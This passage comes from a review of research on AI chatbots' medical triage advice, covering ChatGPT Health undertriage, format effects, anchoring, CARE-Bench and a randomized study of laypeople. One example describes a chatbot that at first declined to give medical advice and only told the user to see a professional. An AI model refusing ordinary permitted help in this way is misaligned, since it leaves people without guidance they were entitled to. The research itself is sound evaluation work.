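| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
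| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency room now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

The 51.6% undertriage rate attracted the most attention, but it comes from only two scenarios: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone who lacks insulin. ChatGPT Health undertriaged in 33 of the 64 responses, always advising a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. It mentioned that the asthma patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, but described it as reassuring that he was "still speaking in full sentences".

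Later in January the researchers tested ChatGPT Health on four classic emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 lowers the undertriage rate to 33 out of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, because both depend heavily on which few emergencies the researchers chose. The variants add little information, since they repeat the same medical case. One of the journal's reviewers made this point in the *Peer Review File*, saying that a model isn't really tested 960 times if the variations hardly affect its answers.

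ChatGPT Health overtriaged 95.3% of home-care cases when given only symptoms and history, but 34.4% when also given test results and examination findings. For example, it usually advised a man with a sore throat and mild fever to see a doctor, often to check for a bacterial infection, but it never did so when the message included a negative test for that infection. It sent none of the home-care patients to an emergency room. Some of this overtriage seems reasonably cautious, since the model lacked information and was instructed not to ask for it.

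In cases where two levels were acceptable, the remarks from family and friends raised the share of responses that differed from the model's usual choice from 3.3% to 13.3%, although nearly all of the changed responses were still acceptable. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out an important difference.

Extra information could also make responses less safe. In one scenario, a 27-year-old man reported suicidal thoughts. When the message gave only his symptoms and history, all 16 responses came with a banner linking to a crisis line. When it also included normal laboratory results, none did, although those results have no bearing on his risk. The researchers then wrote more scenarios like this and found no consistent relation between the banner's appearance and the patient's risk.

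### Whether the answer format caused the failures

According to the trade publication Pulse, OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) partially replicated the study in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They attributed the triage failures to the instructions that turned a patient's message into an exam question, especially the requirement to answer with a single letter.

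They wrote 17 scenarios of their own, including asthma and ketoacidosis, and gave them to five general-purpose models: GPT-5.2, two Claude models and two Gemini models. In one condition, the models received the exam instructions. In the other, they received only a message like one a patient might type, and answered freely. Two language models then classified each free answer by the level of care it recommended.

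Accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher with the patient-style messages, at about 70%. All five models recognised ketoacidosis as an emergency every time in both formats. For one version of the asthma patient's message, the models gave 12 correct answers out of 25 with the exam instructions and 20 out of 25 without them. For a shorter version, they got 25 out of 25 either way.

A further experiment tested whether requiring a letter as the answer changed the models' advice. The researchers kept the description of the asthma attack the same and asked each model 25 times for a letter and 25 times for an answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to choose a letter and 25 times when it answered in its own words. The counts were 6 and 25 for Gemini 3 Flash, and 0 and 25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

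This is good evidence that the answer format can make a model look worse than it is, but much weaker evidence about ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test because it was not available in their region. They also ran some of the original study's prompts, and those results do not fit their explanation well.

With the original asthma prompt that gave only symptoms and history, ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in just 1 of the 16 variants. GPT-5.2 received the same 16 prompts, including the demand for a letter answer, and recommended emergency care in all of them, so the format alone cannot explain the difference. The underlying model may explain it, since ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5 mini, according to the researchers' log as reported in the study's supplement. Other features of the product could also have contributed.

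Fraile Navarro and colleagues then removed the exam instructions, in two steps, from one variant of the asthma prompt and one of the ketoacidosis prompt. Emergency recommendations became less common, though they should have become more common if the instructions had been preventing good advice.

| Prompt given to the five models | Asthma: emergency care advised | Ketoacidosis: emergency care advised |
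|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, with exam instructions | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Patient's question kept, exam instructions removed | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10, with the judges split on one more |
| Symptoms and background only | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10, with the judges split on two more |

These numbers are small, and the language models that judged the free answers were not always reliable. In the three cases where the judges disagreed, one classified the answer as emergency care and the other as the least urgent level. The ketoacidosis prompt was also an odd choice for this check because it left out laboratory results, and all five of ChatGPT Health's ketoacidosis errors came from the version that included them.

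Claude Opus 4.6 did show a weakness with the original prompts. It recommended emergency care for ketoacidosis in all eight variants without a remark from family or friends, but in only one of the eight with one. For asthma, it did so in five variants without a remark and two with one. Ramaswamy and colleagues had found that such remarks affected ChatGPT Health only when two levels of care were acceptable, but here they affected Claude's recommendations in clear emergencies.

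Before publication, a reviewer of the original study suggested allowing open-ended answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that fixed choices made the results reproducible, and acknowledged in the paper that free conversation might produce more hedged advice. They did not test other wordings of the prompt. They also argued that incomplete messages from real consumers were unlikely to produce better results than their tidy vignettes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagree because a real conversation also lets the model ask questions, which neither study tested.

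The replication shows that requiring a single-letter answer can make some models appear to fail, but not that this requirement caused ChatGPT Health's failures. An exam format can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. It may prevent the model from asking questions, and it reduces a paragraph of advice to one letter.

Forced choice does not always lead to missed emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot 112 psychiatric cases, each in a long message containing every relevant fact, and asked it to choose one of four levels of urgency. The chatbots undertriaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. In 97.1% of all their errors, they chose too high a level of urgency. The missed emergencies resemble the asthma case in that the chatbots often recognised that the person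 was deteriorating badly, but chose less urgent care because a familiar sign of an emergency, such as an active intention to die, was absent.

More freedom in answering does not guarantee that a model will catch emergencies, either. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test on patients' questions about breathing problems, in which some responses gave no explicit recommendation. In 50 responses to high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4 times, Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 times and Grok 4.1 11 times.

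### Before there is a case to diagnose

Even the patient-style messages in the replication described the problem reasonably fully, whereas people often start with less. Yining Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, give the example of someone who types that they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. The *preformulation gap* is their term for the distance between a vague or misleading first message and a problem a clinician could work with. Doctors normally close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study the paper cites, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

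When the researchers typed the vomiting message into ChatGPT, the reply first listed possible causes and the symptoms of food poisoning. It then recommended small sips of fluid and bland food such as toast and rice, and gave reasons to seek urgent care. It asked questions only at the end, including one about major medical conditions. The imagined patient has diabetes, has skipped an insulin injection and is breathing strangely, which suggests ketoacidosis. If they stop reading at the food advice, they may never mention any of this.

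To see how common this order was, the researchers wrote four cases with harmless-sounding or very short openings: vomiting, upper abdominal pain, chest pain and a sore leg. They gave the cases to three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The patient's messages followed a fixed script, so each new fact arrived whether or not the model had asked for it. Each model went through every case twice, first with no special instructions and then with instructions to ask a few questions before giving advice, correct any dangerous plan, recommend a level of care and write a summary for a clinician. The instructions did not mention any of the diseases.

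| Behaviour | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| First reply asked at least three questions that bore on urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Model corrected a dangerous plan once the patient mentioned it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Conversation included a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

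The models clearly had the medical knowledge, because all three recognised possible ketoacidosis and advised more urgent care once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin. They also did better from the start in the chest-pain case, where the opening sounded alarming and every first reply included questions and emergency warnings. They struggled mostly when the opening sounded harmless. When the patient with a sore leg thought it was a pulled muscle, all three models suggested treatment for a muscle strain before asking about the risk of a blood clot.

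A fixed script cannot show whether the model would have found the important fact for itself, because the patient eventually volunteers it. For the vomiting and leg cases, Yining Hua and colleagues therefore used a simulated patient that gave medical facts only in answer to questions. At set points it announced a risky plan, so every model had a chance to correct it. The patient revealed a long car journey, a risk factor for a clot, in all six conversations about the sore leg. In the vomiting conversations, the patient revealed the diabetes before mentioning skipping insulin in only one of the three without the instruction, and in none of the three with it.

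A model therefore needs to ask the right questions before it answers. One that asked the pregnant woman only about pain and fever would fail in the same way.

The demonstration is small, with one attempt per model at each case under each condition, and the researchers who wrote the cases also reviewed the transcripts. They did not test doctors, who might also miss the diabetes in a short exchange of text messages. Giving some advice before asking questions can also be reasonable, especially for someone who may need help quickly. The paper does not estimate how often this harms patients, but it identifies a failure that a test starting from a complete case cannot detect.

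### Fixing on the first complaint

A model may also fail to use facts that someone else has obtained. Srirag and colleagues tested this with conversations between a triage nurse and a patient in an emergency department. The nurse asks the questions, and the model reads along and rates the urgency of the case on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

The researchers used language models to turn each of 425 emergency department records, whose urgency level was known, into a conversation. Two emergency clinicians wrote another 50 conversations. Six models judged each conversation at five points. The first was after four turns, which contain the *chief complaint*, the main reason the patient gives for coming. The last was at the end, after the nurse had asked about the patient's history and measured vital signs. For comparison, the models also judged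 the full original records.

The score, called quadratic weighted kappa, penalizes large mistakes more than small ones:

score = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error expected by chance).

An error of one level counts as 1 and an error of four levels as 16. If chance would give an average of 4 and a model's average is 1.2, the score is 1 − 1.2 ÷ 4 = 0.7. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance.

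Every model scored lower on the conversations than on the complete records, where scores ranged from 0.592 (GPT-5.5) to 0.701 (Claude Opus 4.6). Scores on the conversations levelled off after the first four turns, although they should have risen towards the complete-record scores as the conversation went on if the models made use of it. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse at later points than at the first. Scores did not improve significantly with additional turns in the conversations by clinicians either.

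The researchers deleted parts of the conversation to see which ones affected the scores. Deleting later exchanges made almost no difference, but deleting the first four turns shifted the scores by up to 0.21, and the effect lasted through the rest of the conversation. When they moved those four turns to the end, the scores returned to normal once the model reached them.

Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring on the chief complaint. Anchoring usually means giving too much weight to whatever comes first, but the last result suggests that the models rely on the complaint itself, wherever it appears. Order seems to matter too, because shuffling the exchanges changed the scores.

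The conversations contained enough information for a better judgment. Three expert clinicians read 50 of the simulated ones and, at each of the five points, could decide or wait for more. They tended to wait, and scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943. The models had the same choice but mostly decided earlier, and the best of them, a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, scored 0.295. Deciding early explains only part of the gap, because the models also did poorly when they judged the complete conversation.

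The models could find relevant details in the later turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 agreed on an average of 3.8 warning signs in the most urgent simulated cases and 1.8 in the least urgent. But finding a warning sign did not lead to the right level. For the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, they calculated the *surprisal* of the correct level:

surprisal = −ln(probability the model gives to the correct level).

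As the evidence accumulated, the models typically became less confident in the right answer. Average surprisal, which falls as a model becomes more confident in the right answer, rose by 0.74 to 1.82 between the first and last points, depending on the model. A rise of 0.74 divides the probability of the right answer by about 2.1 (e^0.74), and a rise of 1.82 divides it by about 6.2.

Turning on the models' reasoning modes did not solve the problem. Four of the six models did worse with every alternative method the researchers tried, including reasoning at length, planning the answer in steps and taking a majority vote over five responses. The models' ratings also clustered at levels 2 and 3, and every model rated some of the most urgent cases too low.

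The clinicians' scores are surprisingly high, given that studies of real emergency departments find frequent triage errors. The simulated conversations may have contained clearer clues than real ones, since language models wrote them from complete records. This makes it harder to generalize the gap between clinicians and models to a real department, but the models had the same clues and still scored lower. The experiment also concerns a nurse's triage decision with measured vital signs, not advice to a person at home.

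### Correct advice without a clear next step

A model can give medically correct advice and still leave a person unsure what to do. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) includes ChatGPT's reply to a user who says only that they feel dizzy and asks what to do. ChatGPT first tells the user to sit or lie down, sip water and perhaps eat something, and then to call 911 if the dizziness is new or severe, or comes with any of more than a dozen other symptoms. Next, it lists common causes and ends with several questions.

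All of this is relevant to dizziness, but the user has received advice for staying at home, advice for an emergency and a request for more information, with little indication of which comes first. The researchers think the model should have asked a few questions and given brief safety advice, because the user's message gave too little information to choose a level of care.

The CARE-Bench benchmark tests whether models choose the right next step as a patient reveals more. GPT-5.5 rewrote existing medical dialogues and consultations into 500 cases with up to three stages each, and people reviewed them. At each stage, the model receives everything the patient has said so far and writes a free-form reply. GPT-5.5 then classifies the reply as one of four actions.

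The main test used 269 stages and 11 models. In one condition the models received only the patient's words, and in the other they also received a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The table shows the average share of replies that communicated the right action.

| Right action at that stage | No instruction | Short instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more information | 19.0% | 33.5% |
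| Self-care or monitoring | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Non-urgent professional care | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Urgent care | 72.9% | 75.8% |

The models were best at recognising urgent cases and worst at recognising cases that needed more information. When they should have asked for that information, they most often recommended a non-urgent visit to a professional. A patient who follows this safe-sounding advice may end the conversation before mentioning a fact that makes the case urgent or a visit unnecessary.

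Models did better at the final stage, when they had all the facts. On the public part of the test, average accuracy without the instruction was 46.5% over all stages and 59.2% at the final stage. With the instruction, it was 58.4% and 73.9%. The final stages contain a different mix of right answers, so the extra facts may not explain all of the improvement. Even with the instruction, the models got every stage of a case right only 34.9% of the time.

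Reducing one kind of error often increased another. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed only 9.8% of urgent cases but recommended professional care in 56.9% of the cases that did not yet call for it. Medical training did not guarantee good results. The medical model HuatuoGPT-o1, which had beaten a general model of the same size on MedQA, missed 86.3% of urgent cases without the instruction and 56.9% with it. MedGemma 27B, another medical model, missed 23.5% without it and 27.5% with it. It is unclear from these results which parts of the models' training caused the differences.

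The low scores for asking questions may partly reflect the test's limit of 300 tokens per reply. The researchers estimate that this limit may have affected 14.3% of the replies written without the instruction. It could cut off a model's questions if they come last, as ChatGPT's did in the dizziness example.

A reply that contains several actions is also hard to classify as just one. Two people checked 120 of GPT-5.5's decisions. One agreed with 95% and the other with 85%, and the difficult cases included replies that mixed questions with advice. GPT-5.5 was given the complete reply each time, whereas a dizzy person might stop reading at the advice to sip water.

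## A randomized study of laypeople using chatbots

The study by Bean and colleagues covered every step from the model's knowledge to a person's decision, unlike the tests with scripts and simulated patients. They randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to consult a chatbot or to manage without one. Random assignment matters because people who choose to ask a chatbot may differ from those who don't, for example in age, education or how worried they are.

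### Ten scenarios and five levels of care

The researchers recruited participants between August and October 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and gave each £2.25. They balanced each group to resemble the UK adult population. Three groups got a chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. Participants did not know which model they had. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Most people worked through two scenarios, and the researchers continued until each of the four groups had given 600 responses.

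In each scenario, the participant was the patient. In one, they were a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema with friends. The scenario also described the student's life and medical history, including details irrelevant to the headache, so participants had to decide what to mention. The ten cases ranged from a common cold and an allergy to a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain.

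For each scenario, participants had to choose the healthcare service they needed: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also had to name all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice.

Three doctors wrote the scenarios, starting from national clinical guidance, and revised each one until they agreed on the best disposition. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each case. The researchers combined the four lists into one list of relevant conditions per scenario. For the student's headache, the list included meningitis and cluster headache as well as the haemorrhage.

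The second question was marked more leniently than the first. Naming any one condition on the list counted as correct, and wrong guesses were not penalized. For the first question, the disposition had to match the doctors' choice exactly, so a participant who chose the emergency department when the answer was an ambulance got the same mark as one who chose to stay at home.

Bean and colleagues also gave the complete scenarios and both questions directly to the three models, 60 times per scenario. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of these responses and chose the right disposition in 56.3%.

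### Choosing care and naming the illness

Chatbot users chose the right level of care about as often as the control group. Across all four groups, 43.0% of responses were right, and no chatbot group did better than 44.2%. Choosing at random among the five options would be right 20% of the time. In every group, participants tended to choose care less urgent than the case required, which is more dangerous than choosing care that is too urgent.

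The differences between the chatbot groups and the control group were not statistically significant, but the study could have missed a small one. For two groups of 600 responses with accuracy near 43%,

margin of error for the difference = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.43 × 0.57 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.056.

The study would probably not have detected a change of 3 or 4 percentage points, in either direction, in how often people chose the right care when using a chatbot. The true margin of error is probably a little wider, because the calculation treats all 600 responses as independent, although most participants gave two.

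Chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions. Fewer than 34.5% of responses in each chatbot group included one, and the control group had 1.76 times the odds of doing so (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if chatbot users had succeeded exactly 34.5% of the time, the control group's success rate would be about 48%. The actual rate must be somewhat lower, since 34.5% is an upper limit, and Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* puts it above 40%. The control group also did better at naming the more serious "red flag" conditions.

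The researchers' publicity went further than these results. In a subheading of their press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) call chatbots less helpful than search engines. On a project page, Bean and colleagues say that people are "better off not using chatbots". That fairly describes the result for naming conditions, but there was no detectable difference in the choice of care. The control group could also use any source or none, so the study did not compare chatbots with search engines alone.

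Participants seem not to have noticed that the chatbots weren't helping. Compared with the control group, those who had used GPT-4o were about as confident in their choice of care and more willing to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Where the right answer got lost

To find out where the models' knowledge was lost, Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions. The table gives the results for each model. Its third row shows the 95% confidence interval for the average number of relevant conditions participants listed, which was 0.55 to 0.67 for the control group.

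| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions in the participant's answer | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |
| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone and in 68.6% of conversations with participants, but participants named one in less than 34.5% of their final answers. The first drop is about 26 percentage points and the second is at least 34, so more of the loss came after the model had named a relevant condition than before.

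When the researchers tested the models alone, they asked directly for the relevant conditions. A participant might only have asked whether to see a doctor, which the model could answer without naming any condition. Some of the first drop may therefore come from the different question, and the rest from facts that participants left out, so these figures don't measure the probability that each link holds.

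The second drop, from 68.6% to 34.5%, means that at most about half the participants who saw a relevant condition in the conversation went on to list one. The share may be lower, because some participants may have listed a relevant condition even though the chatbot had mentioned none. If 5 in every 100 did, only about 30 of the 69 who saw one listed one, or 43%. In at least a third of all conversations, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition and the participant's final answer included none.

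The chatbots gave about twice as many wrong suggestions as right ones, so people weren't ignoring a clear diagnosis. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were on the doctors' lists. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were right, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

Llama 3 named a relevant condition most often when tested alone on the complete scenarios, but GPT-4o's users listed slightly more relevant conditions than Llama 3's users did. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in the largest share of conversations, yet its users listed the fewest. The differences between the models are small, and some could be due to chance. Still, a developer who chose among the three by their scores when tested alone would not have helped users.

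Commentators have mostly described the problem as one of communication. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that the models had the knowledge but the difficulty lay in their interaction with people. Gezzer Ortega, a surgeon interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, also called it a communication gap rather than a knowledge gap. This explanation fits the results for naming conditions, but for choosing care it fits GPT-4o better than Llama 3. A participant who gave Llama 3 the whole scenario and always followed its advice would have chosen the right level of care 48.8% of the time, only about six percentage points above the participants' average. With GPT-4o, the gain would have been about 22 points.

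Danielle Bitterman, a researcher at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham who studies how patients use AI, offered an explanation in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. She said models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports and get much less experience of the open-ended decisions doctors learn to make in practice. The models' scores may also have been lower because they had to choose one of five options. Fraile Navarro and colleagues later found that some models gave safer advice in their own words than when they had to pick a letter.

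### Thirty conversations and two headaches

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the 1,800 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in response to a question from the model, and the other nine never did. Because the sample is only 30 conversations, the true share that began with partial information could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%.

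In one conversation about gallstones, the participant told Command R+ about stomach pains but not where the pain was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. The New York Times report attributes about half the mistakes to user error. That term is harsh for a person who doesn't know which details point to gallstones. Andrew Bean, the lead author, told the newspaper that users should not necessarily have to write the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do.

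The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model gave a right answer at first, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single phrase that had little to do with the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number, although everyone in the study lived in the UK.

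Participants also used the chatbots in different ways. Several asked mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. Two seem to have trusted the chatbot as they would a person, one of them because it "seemed pretty confident". Another apparently held back some facts to check the chatbot's suggestions against them later. Some conversations recovered from a bad start. In one about renal colic (pain from a kidney stone), Llama 3 misread the symptoms, but the participant redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

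Two participants given the student's case told GPT-4o about a bad headache, a stiff neck and discomfort in bright light. One called it a "terrible headache". GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room and ordinary painkillers, advice that could have been fatal for someone with a bleed around the brain. The other said that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to go to an emergency room or call the emergency services.

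Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistent advice in response to similar messages. However, only the second message said that the pain was sudden, which is a classic sign of this kind of bleed. GPT-4o was right to treat that message as more alarming, but it should not have reassured the first participant, since a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis. The scenario stated that the headache was sudden, so asking the first participant how it began would probably have revealed this.

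### Two tests that did not predict the result

Developers would like to know before releasing a product whether it will fail in this way, without recruiting over a thousand people. Bean and colleagues checked whether developers could have detected the failure with either of two cheaper tests.

The first was MedQA, from which they selected 236 questions that mentioned a condition on the doctors' lists. For each of the 30 pairs of model and scenario, they compared the model's accuracy on the matching questions with its users' accuracy on the scenario. The model scored higher than its users in 26 of the 30 pairs for dispositions and in all 30 for conditions. In several cases, a model got over 80% of the matched questions right while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results.

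Users' lower scores are unsurprising, since their task differed from the exam questions. The lack of correlation is more informative, because it means that a high exam score on a topic such as gallstones did not predict that users would do well on it. But some of the exam scores were very imprecise, which can hide a real relationship. Only six questions matched the tinnitus scenario and ten matched the haemorrhage scenario, so one more right answer could raise a score by 10 to 17 points. The comparison also included only three models, so it cannot show whether a model with a much better exam score would have helped people more. The result adds to the doubts about MedQA's construct validity but doesn't settle them.

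The second test replaced the participants with simulated patients. GPT-4o played someone with no medical knowledge in one of the ten scenarios, consulted one of the three models and then answered the same two questions. The researchers ran ten of these conversations for each pair of model and scenario, or 300 in all. The simulated patients did much better than the human participants on both questions, choosing the right disposition 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

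The simulated patients were also far more consistent than real people. In 26 of the 30 pairs of scenario and model, all ten runs chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one, so ten runs gave little more information than one. Real people given the same scenario and model often chose different levels of care.

The simulation might still have been useful if it had shown which scenarios people found hard. To check, Bean and colleagues fitted a straight line for each model, predicting the human score on a scenario from the simulated one. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, people also scored 30 points higher, while a slope of 0 would mean that simulated scores did not help predict human scores.

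| Model consulted | Slope for dispositions | Slope for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

For dispositions, a 30-point difference in the simulation corresponded to a difference of about 6 to 10 points among people. For conditions, the study found no relationship, but with ten scenarios per model it could have missed a moderate one.

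The instructions to the simulated patient may explain part of this failure. They required GPT-4o to use plain language, keep its messages fairly short and invent no symptoms, but did not require it to forget things, leave out an important symptom or misunderstand the reply. GPT-4o also has medical knowledge, even when playing a patient, and can recognise a good suggestion. The simulated patients' accuracy on dispositions was almost the same as that of the models working alone (57.3% against 56.3%), as one would expect from patients who pass on the facts and accept the answer.

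A more careful simulator, such as the KMed team's, in which the simulated layperson holds some facts back, might do better. But that would address only the facts people leave out. More than half of the loss in this study came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, when a person had to pick it out and use it.

### A closer look at twelve conversations

The researchers released the conversations as a public dataset, HELP-Med. Some of them later worked with colleagues at Heidelberg University to study how well the chatbots handled the conversation itself, using part of that dataset (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026, *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*). They adapted a rating scheme that medical schools use to judge how applicants deal with patients. Two raters marked each conversation as positive, neutral or negative on four qualities, without knowing which model had written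 the replies or whether the participant had chosen the right care.

The chatbots did best at avoiding hostility and worst at structuring, the scheme's term for organising the conversation, getting the essential facts and explaining things in a way that suits the patient. None of the eight conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3 earned a positive mark for structuring. The raters rarely saw a chatbot ask well-aimed questions at the right time, as a doctor would.

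One participant described abdominal pain so bad that it left them curled up, and the chatbot replied that the symptoms would probably pass. When the participant added that this had been going on for months and that they had vomited twice in the past week, the chatbot called it a cause for concern, without explaining why its answer had changed. The participant had to choose a level of care and asked twice how urgent the problem was, but both times the chatbot replied that it could find no information about that.

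Another participant played a 26-year-old new mother who was exhausted and out of breath. The chatbot's first two replies were unhelpful. In one it said that it could not give medical advice, and in the other it told her to consult a professional. It then brought up angina and heart attacks. After she mentioned nearly fainting and looking pale, it listed dehydration, heat exhaustion, anaemia and low blood sugar, without suggesting which was most likely. Anaemia was one of the study's ten scenarios and fits her symptoms well, so the chatbot had named the right condition. A count of mentions would treat this as a success for the model, but a layperson could easily read that list and write down something else.

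The twelve conversations that Amelung and colleagues chose can illustrate a problem, but they are too few and too unusual to show how common it is. For each model in two scenarios, the researchers took the longest successful conversation and the longest failed one, and a conversation may run long because the chatbot isn't helping. They had no doctors' conversations for comparison, and three of the seven researchers had also worked on the original study. In one conversation, the chatbot sent an empty reply, which one rater took for a technical fault and the other for a kind of hostility. If the study's software caused it, the empty reply is weak evidence about the model.

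### Acted illness and chatbots from 2024

The participants were not ill but worked from written cases, which Bean and colleagues used to avoid putting anyone at risk. They accept that this design left out stress and urgency. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on medical AI at Stanford, told the New York Times that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about an invented case. If the chatbot asks something new about a headache, a real patient can check how it feels, while a participant can only reread the case. Real patients also have more reason to read the reply carefully, though fear may make that harder.

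The control group was acting too, so this objection doesn't easily explain why the chatbot users did worse at naming conditions. It could explain the difference only if acting impairs a chatbot conversation more than a web search, which is possible because a conversation depends more on what people say about themselves.

Some evidence suggests that people outside the experiment behave in similar ways. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, collected 11,000 conversations in which people had asked chatbots about health. Some users left out relevant context, and others asked leading questions that could prompt a model to agree with them. But the conversations do not show what people did afterward, so they cannot confirm that the advice failed to help.

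The study used only ten scenarios, and its confidence intervals describe how the results might vary with other participants, not with other illnesses. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions whose symptoms a layperson could describe, and they note that results might differ for rare ones. People may already know something about colds, allergies and kidney stones, which would help the control group. A chatbot might help more when someone's symptoms are hard to identify through a web search. The control group could also use the NHS website, a free and reliable source written for the public. In a country without such a site, people who searched for themselves might do worse.

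How much weight the result for naming conditions deserves is debatable. A person who suspects "something serious in my head" and calls an ambulance has done the right thing without naming any illness. The choice of care matters more to that person's safety, and the groups were about equal on it. Naming the condition still matters because it affects what people tell the doctor and whether they take the problem seriously. The marking also rewards longer lists. A model asked for every relevant condition can easily list several, which may have helped the models reach 94.9% when tested alone.

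The study was generally careful. The researchers registered their plan for the human experiment in advance, although they added the tests of the models alone later to help explain the results. A technical fault stopped GPT-4o and Llama 3 from replying to some people, so the researchers replaced 98 participants. Another 101 people dropped out after starting a scenario, in similar numbers from each group, so dropouts are unlikely to have caused the differences between groups. *Publisher Correction* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) fixed the axis labels on one figure and changed no results.

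The models' age is a more serious limitation. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had retired the model in the study and that its current ones were much better at health questions. According to OpenAI's own data, current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version. More questions could reduce the first of the two losses, in which the model never gets the facts it needs. They would be less help to people who receive several suggestions and cannot tell which is right. As The Decoder pointed out, participants also used the models through a research interface rather than a company's own app, which may have affected their experience.

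Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what chatbots can do. They expect reasoning models and models tuned for medicine to score higher on medical benchmarks, but they leave open whether real users would benefit or whether the gap between the models' scores and the users' would grow instead.

The study did not compare models trained with and without exam rewards, so its results cannot be attributed to that training. To test how exam rewards affect users, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the rewards and one without, and randomly assign people to use one or the other.

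## Studies in clinics and with newer models

OpenAI says more than 40 million people consult ChatGPT about health every day, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), and over 230 million do so every week, according to Alberta Doctors' Digest. If both figures are right, most weekly users ask on only one day of the week.

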